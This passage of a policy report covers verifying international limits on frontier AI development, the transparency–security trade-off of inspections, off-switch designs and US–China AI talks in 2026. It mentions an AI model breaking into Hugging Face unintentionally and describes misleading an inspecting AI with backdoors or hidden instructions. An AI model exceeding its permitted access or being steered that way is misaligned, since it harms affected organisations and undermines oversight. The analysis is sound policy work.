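Protection could also stop weak attackers but not strong ones. Fences, vehicle barriers and a few interceptors would help against terrorists or a small drone raid, but the United States or China could still destroy the site. The superpowers had a similar argument over missile defence. In 1967, the United States announced a "thin" system called Sentinel, which it said was meant to stop a small Chinese attack. Critics feared that the Soviet Union would see it as the first stage of a thicker one.

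Deliberate vulnerability also has practical limits. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily keep its AI industry exposed enough to reassure a rival, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to private firms. After the attacks of 2026, those firms and their insurers have their own reasons to protect data centres, whatever governments think about stability. An understanding against fortification would therefore have to allow most ordinary protection and focus on the few measures that could shield a frontier project from a major power. The main ones are deep burial, which satellites can detect, and training across many sites, which they cannot.

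## Verification and agreed limits

A government that agreed to limit its AI projects, or to leave its data centres unfortified, would want proof that its rival had done the same. Spies and satellites can supply only some of that proof. Researchers have proposed ways for states to check each other's computing without seeing each other's models. By late 2026 only the simplest of these methods were ready to use, and the United States and China had announced no limits on AI development that would require such checks.

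### What states would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a state declares from looking for what it might be hiding. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its owner describes and meets the agreed rules. They also have to confirm that the owner has declared all the work done in its known data centres and is not hiding another data centre or a scattered collection of chips.

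How much computing power a cheat would need to hide depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach 10²⁴ operations if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 chip in training.

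| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 30 kilowatts | About five years |
| 1,000 | Up to 2 megawatts | About a month |
| 50,000 | Up to 100 megawatts | About 14 hours |

Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 such chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies.

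A looser limit would be much easier to verify. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach it, so inspectors could concentrate on larger clusters. But a looser limit would also permit more capable models, and better algorithms let developers achieve more each year with the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek's R1, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

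### Methods and their weaknesses

| Method | Readiness | How a state might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Register of chips | Feasible for new chips, slow for those already sold | Smuggling or a secret factory |
| Location checks | Early versions exist | Extracting a chip's secret key |
| Inspectors and cameras | Could start at once | Keeping chips at undeclared sites |
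| Power sensors and network taps | Need development and testing | Disguising forbidden work |
| Re-running recorded training | Needs further research | Forging records |
| AI inspectors | Need secure computers that both states trust | Misleading the AI |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start at once | Using a small, loyal team |

A gigawatt campus is easy to find from space, but a two-megawatt cluster would fit in an ordinary industrial building. States would need to track the chips themselves to find a cluster that small. The few companies that make advanced AI chips could record each one as it left the factory and report who bought it. Chips already in use are harder to track. If a country has five million and investigators locate 99 per cent of them, the country could use the other 50,000 to complete, within a month, a training run about 50 times larger than MIRI's limit.

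A server at a known location can help locate a chip by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less. Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in 2025. The software can show that a chip has probably left the country, but not which building it is in.

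States could begin on-site inspections immediately if they let foreign inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. Checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1 per cent of the chips declared at a site are missing, but only a 26 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent are missing. According to the paper, anyone evading a ban on large training runs would probably spread the work covertly over many uninspected sites.

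Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals during training and immediately gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but prevents the developer from changing the record later. The inspectors then choose stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a computer they trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved state.

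Suppose a training run occupied 100,000 chips for 100 days and the developer's record divides it into 100,000 stretches. If the developer faked 1 per cent of the stretches, inspectors who repeat 300 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Repeating 300 would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips about a month. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies between their results and the record, and a cheat could try to hide within them.

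Records also don't show work that the developer left out. Power sensors could help by showing how hard the chips had been running, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. The comparison would have to be very accurate, because a site with 100,000 chips that failed to account for 10 per cent of their time in one month could have carried out a secret run ten times larger than MIRI's limit.

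Network taps would record the traffic between chips. Chips training one model together usually exchange far more data than chips serving customers, so the traffic helps to distinguish the two. But it would not reliably reveal automated AI research, which looks much like ordinary customer use. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would not cover this work, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research itself.

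Judging what code is for requires reading it, but AI companies would be very reluctant to show theirs to a foreign inspector. An AI system could read it instead. The two states would build a computer together, cut it off from outside networks and load a model that both had examined. The developer would supply its code, data and records. The AI would report only whether the project complied, and both states would then watch technicians erase everything else.

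The state that supplied the inspecting AI might have planted a backdoor in it, and the developer might hide instructions in its own files to mislead the AI. Even if the AI gives only yes-or-no answers, inspectors can learn confidential information by asking enough questions, since 20 such answers can single out one possibility in a million. Each state would also have to trust the hardware, which is difficult when a company from one side made the chips.

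Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, determined states could get round most checks built into chips or attached to them. They found plausible solutions to every difficulty they identified, but many of the devices needed did not exist yet. AI has since become much better at programming and mathematics, which may speed up the design work. Somebody would still have to manufacture the devices, install them and let rivals try to break them.

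In the meantime, states could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group determined to keep a secret. Combining several imperfect methods could still help. If three methods each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them exposed it.

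### What inspections give away

Governments have often refused inspections even when they might have gained from an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose it to attack. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming, even though both would save money by stopping.

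Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those organisations in December 1998. Iraq had weapons programmes to hide for part of the period after the war, but it was also right to think that inspections could help an attacker choose targets.

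Inspecting data centres could make them easier to attack, though the risk would depend on what information was disclosed. Declaring the location of a gigawatt campus gives away little, because it is already visible in satellite images. Inspectors who trace its power cables and study its cooling controls might learn which equipment the campus cannot run without. A network tap installed for monitoring could let in malware. A state that protects its chips by spreading them over many unmarked buildings would lose much of that protection if it listed the buildings.

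Under MAIM, large AI projects are supposed to remain vulnerable, so this kind of exposure would partly serve MAIM's purpose. A state that learned how to disable a rival's cluster would be better able to threaten that cluster. But the cluster's owner would be giving up protection and would want something in return.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used across much of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

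Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspections could reveal too much. An inspector who examines a leading AI model, its training data and how people use it might learn about weapons, intelligence work and valuable commercial secrets, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

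One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise. A group of leading states and companies, called a cartel in the proposal, would agree that weapons should use AI with distinctive hardware, safety features or digital markings. Governments have created such differences before. Long-range missiles and space rockets began with much the same launch arrangements in the 1960s, but the superpowers later put their missiles in underground silos and kept launching satellites from the surface. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

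Distinctive military systems would make a saboteur less likely to disrupt a nuclear command computer while aiming at a commercial model, but they would also show an enemy what to attack. They would do less about a race to superintelligence, which a company could win with entirely civilian equipment. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the leading countries will reach major advances at about the same time, so they are not trying to solve the problem that worries MAIM's proponents.

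Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because their methods are meant to weaken the trade-off. If a sealed computer can confirm that a training run was legal without revealing the model, inspectors no longer have to choose between seeing too little and seeing too much. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism fits the methods that states could use today. It could turn out to be too strong, at least for large training runs, if the technology improves, but better technology would not help a state that needed to keep the location of its chips secret.

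### Whether threats encourage inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will rush to build verification systems without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could provide one. A state that expected its rivals to attack any suspicious project would want to show that its own projects were harmless. The same threat would then help enforce any limits the states agreed on. Critics reply that a state under threat has more reason to hide its projects, as Iran did when it refused to readmit inspectors after the 2025 attacks.

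The owner of a harmless project can have good reason either to accept inspection or to refuse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner sees a 30 per cent chance of attack if it refuses, and that an attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success. It then has an 18 per cent chance of losing the project. If it accepts, inspectors learn enough to raise an attack's chance of success to 90 per cent, so accepting is better only if the chance of an attack falls below 20 per cent.

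The threat of attack therefore helps if inspection makes the owner safe, and backfires if the owner expects an attack anyway. Iran had little reason to expect safety, since Israel attacked it on the day inspectors were due at a new plant. The owner of a dangerous project would refuse inspection in either case. If owners of harmless projects could rely on being left alone, most would accept, and a refusal would be a useful warning sign. Otherwise, a refusal would be very weak evidence of danger.

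The Cold War offers some support for combining threats with talks. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about the Soviet missiles already there. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived in 1983, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated these missiles on both sides and allowed on-site inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union by then, also wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, so the threat was not the only cause. The case also differs from AI sabotage because NATO could later remove the weapons it threatened to deploy, whereas sabotage could destroy the trust that inspections need.

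Barnett and Scher see mutual threats of sabotage as a possible step toward a verified agreement, and ask whether credible promises of non-aggression or a share of AI's benefits could help states make the transition. Either would give the owner in the example a reason to allow inspections. Threats alone make it more dangerous to refuse inspections without making it safe to accept them.

### Who judges a breach and who may act

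Inspectors can only report what they find. Somebody then has to decide whether it breaks the agreement and how to respond, and proposals differ greatly on both points.

| Arrangement | Who decides there is a breach | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM without a treaty | Each state for itself | Any state able to sabotage the project |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A council led by the United States and China, which also make their own checks | The coalition, with sanctions and, if needed, disruption |
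| Joint off-switch | The governments that hold its keys | The same governments, by stopping the chips |
| International control of most frontier computing | The members of an international organisation, by vote | The organisation, a minority of members or, as a last resort, one state |

MIRI's draft would start with a small Executive Council so that the two leading AI powers could act quickly. Those two powers could put great pressure on a third country that broke the rules. MIRI has long accepted that this might involve force. In 2023, as MIRI recalls, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

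A council dominated by two countries would be much weaker if one of them were suspected of a violation. If China thought the United States was breaking the treaty and the United States denied it, China would have to back down or act alone, as it would under MAIM. The treaty would still give China better evidence and a clearer rule to cite, which might persuade other countries to support it.

Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world halt dangerous AI on demand. A narrower kind of joint off-switch would be built into the hardware. For example, chips could require a current digital licence and stop running if the governments holding the keys refused to renew it. Stopping chips this way would be faster than sabotage, break nothing and leave no doubt about who was responsible.

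The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of voting to stop a real breach and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to stop a harmless project. If any one of them can stop the chips, they will shut down 23 per cent of the harmless projects they consider. If all five must agree, they will stop only 33 per cent of real breaches. If three of the five must agree, they will stop 94 per cent of real breaches and almost no harmless projects.

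The arrangement works less well with two governments. A country breaking the rules would not vote to stop itself, so a switch that needed both votes would be useless. If either could stop the other's chips, each would hold a weapon it might use in an unrelated crisis. They could instead build a switch that stopped both countries' largest clusters at once. Either country could then halt the race but could not win it that way, although a country far behind would lose less by using the switch.

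Hackers would also try to seize control of any off-switch built into AI chips, and armed forces would refuse to depend on chips that a rival could turn off. They would want a separate supply of chips without one, and inspectors would have to make sure those chips weren't used to train AI. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

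Under the most centralised arrangement, states would move most frontier computing to a few remote sites supervised by an international organisation. The organisation would punish small breaches by withdrawing access to its best models and serious breaches by withdrawing computing power. Harsher measures would need more votes. Members would also hold an off-switch that perhaps 30 per cent of them, acting together, could use. If the organisation itself became dangerous or fell under one country's control, a state could bomb the sites.

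The low threshold would make it hard for powerful states to protect a dangerous project, because six members of a 20-member organisation could stop it. But six members with little AI of their own might also use the switch to extract money or technology from the others. The United States and China would have to give up control of their most valuable computers, and the last resort would still be for one government to decide to attack.

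### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

Official talks have not come close to any of these designs. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start another dialogue.

In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name suggests more than the two sides agreed. Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits.

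Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the United States and China to go further and discuss the speed of frontier AI development. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would give officials some practice in assessing models together, but it would be far less intrusive than inspecting a data centre.

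The incident channel could be useful sooner. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, though no one at the company intended it. If an American model did the same to a Chinese company, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government. The channel would help less after deliberate sabotage, since the government responsible could deny it.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This appears to extend a November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese state media reported more generally that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's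 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the Shenzhen understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to define a major military action. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it automatically, and an army could remove the need for approval with a software update.

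Trump's position on limits is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. VOA reports that Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that same week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two statements are compatible if Trump wants national rules, but an international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with the second.

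Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, American export records will cover a shrinking share of its chips, and a reliable register will need inspectors inside Chinese factories.
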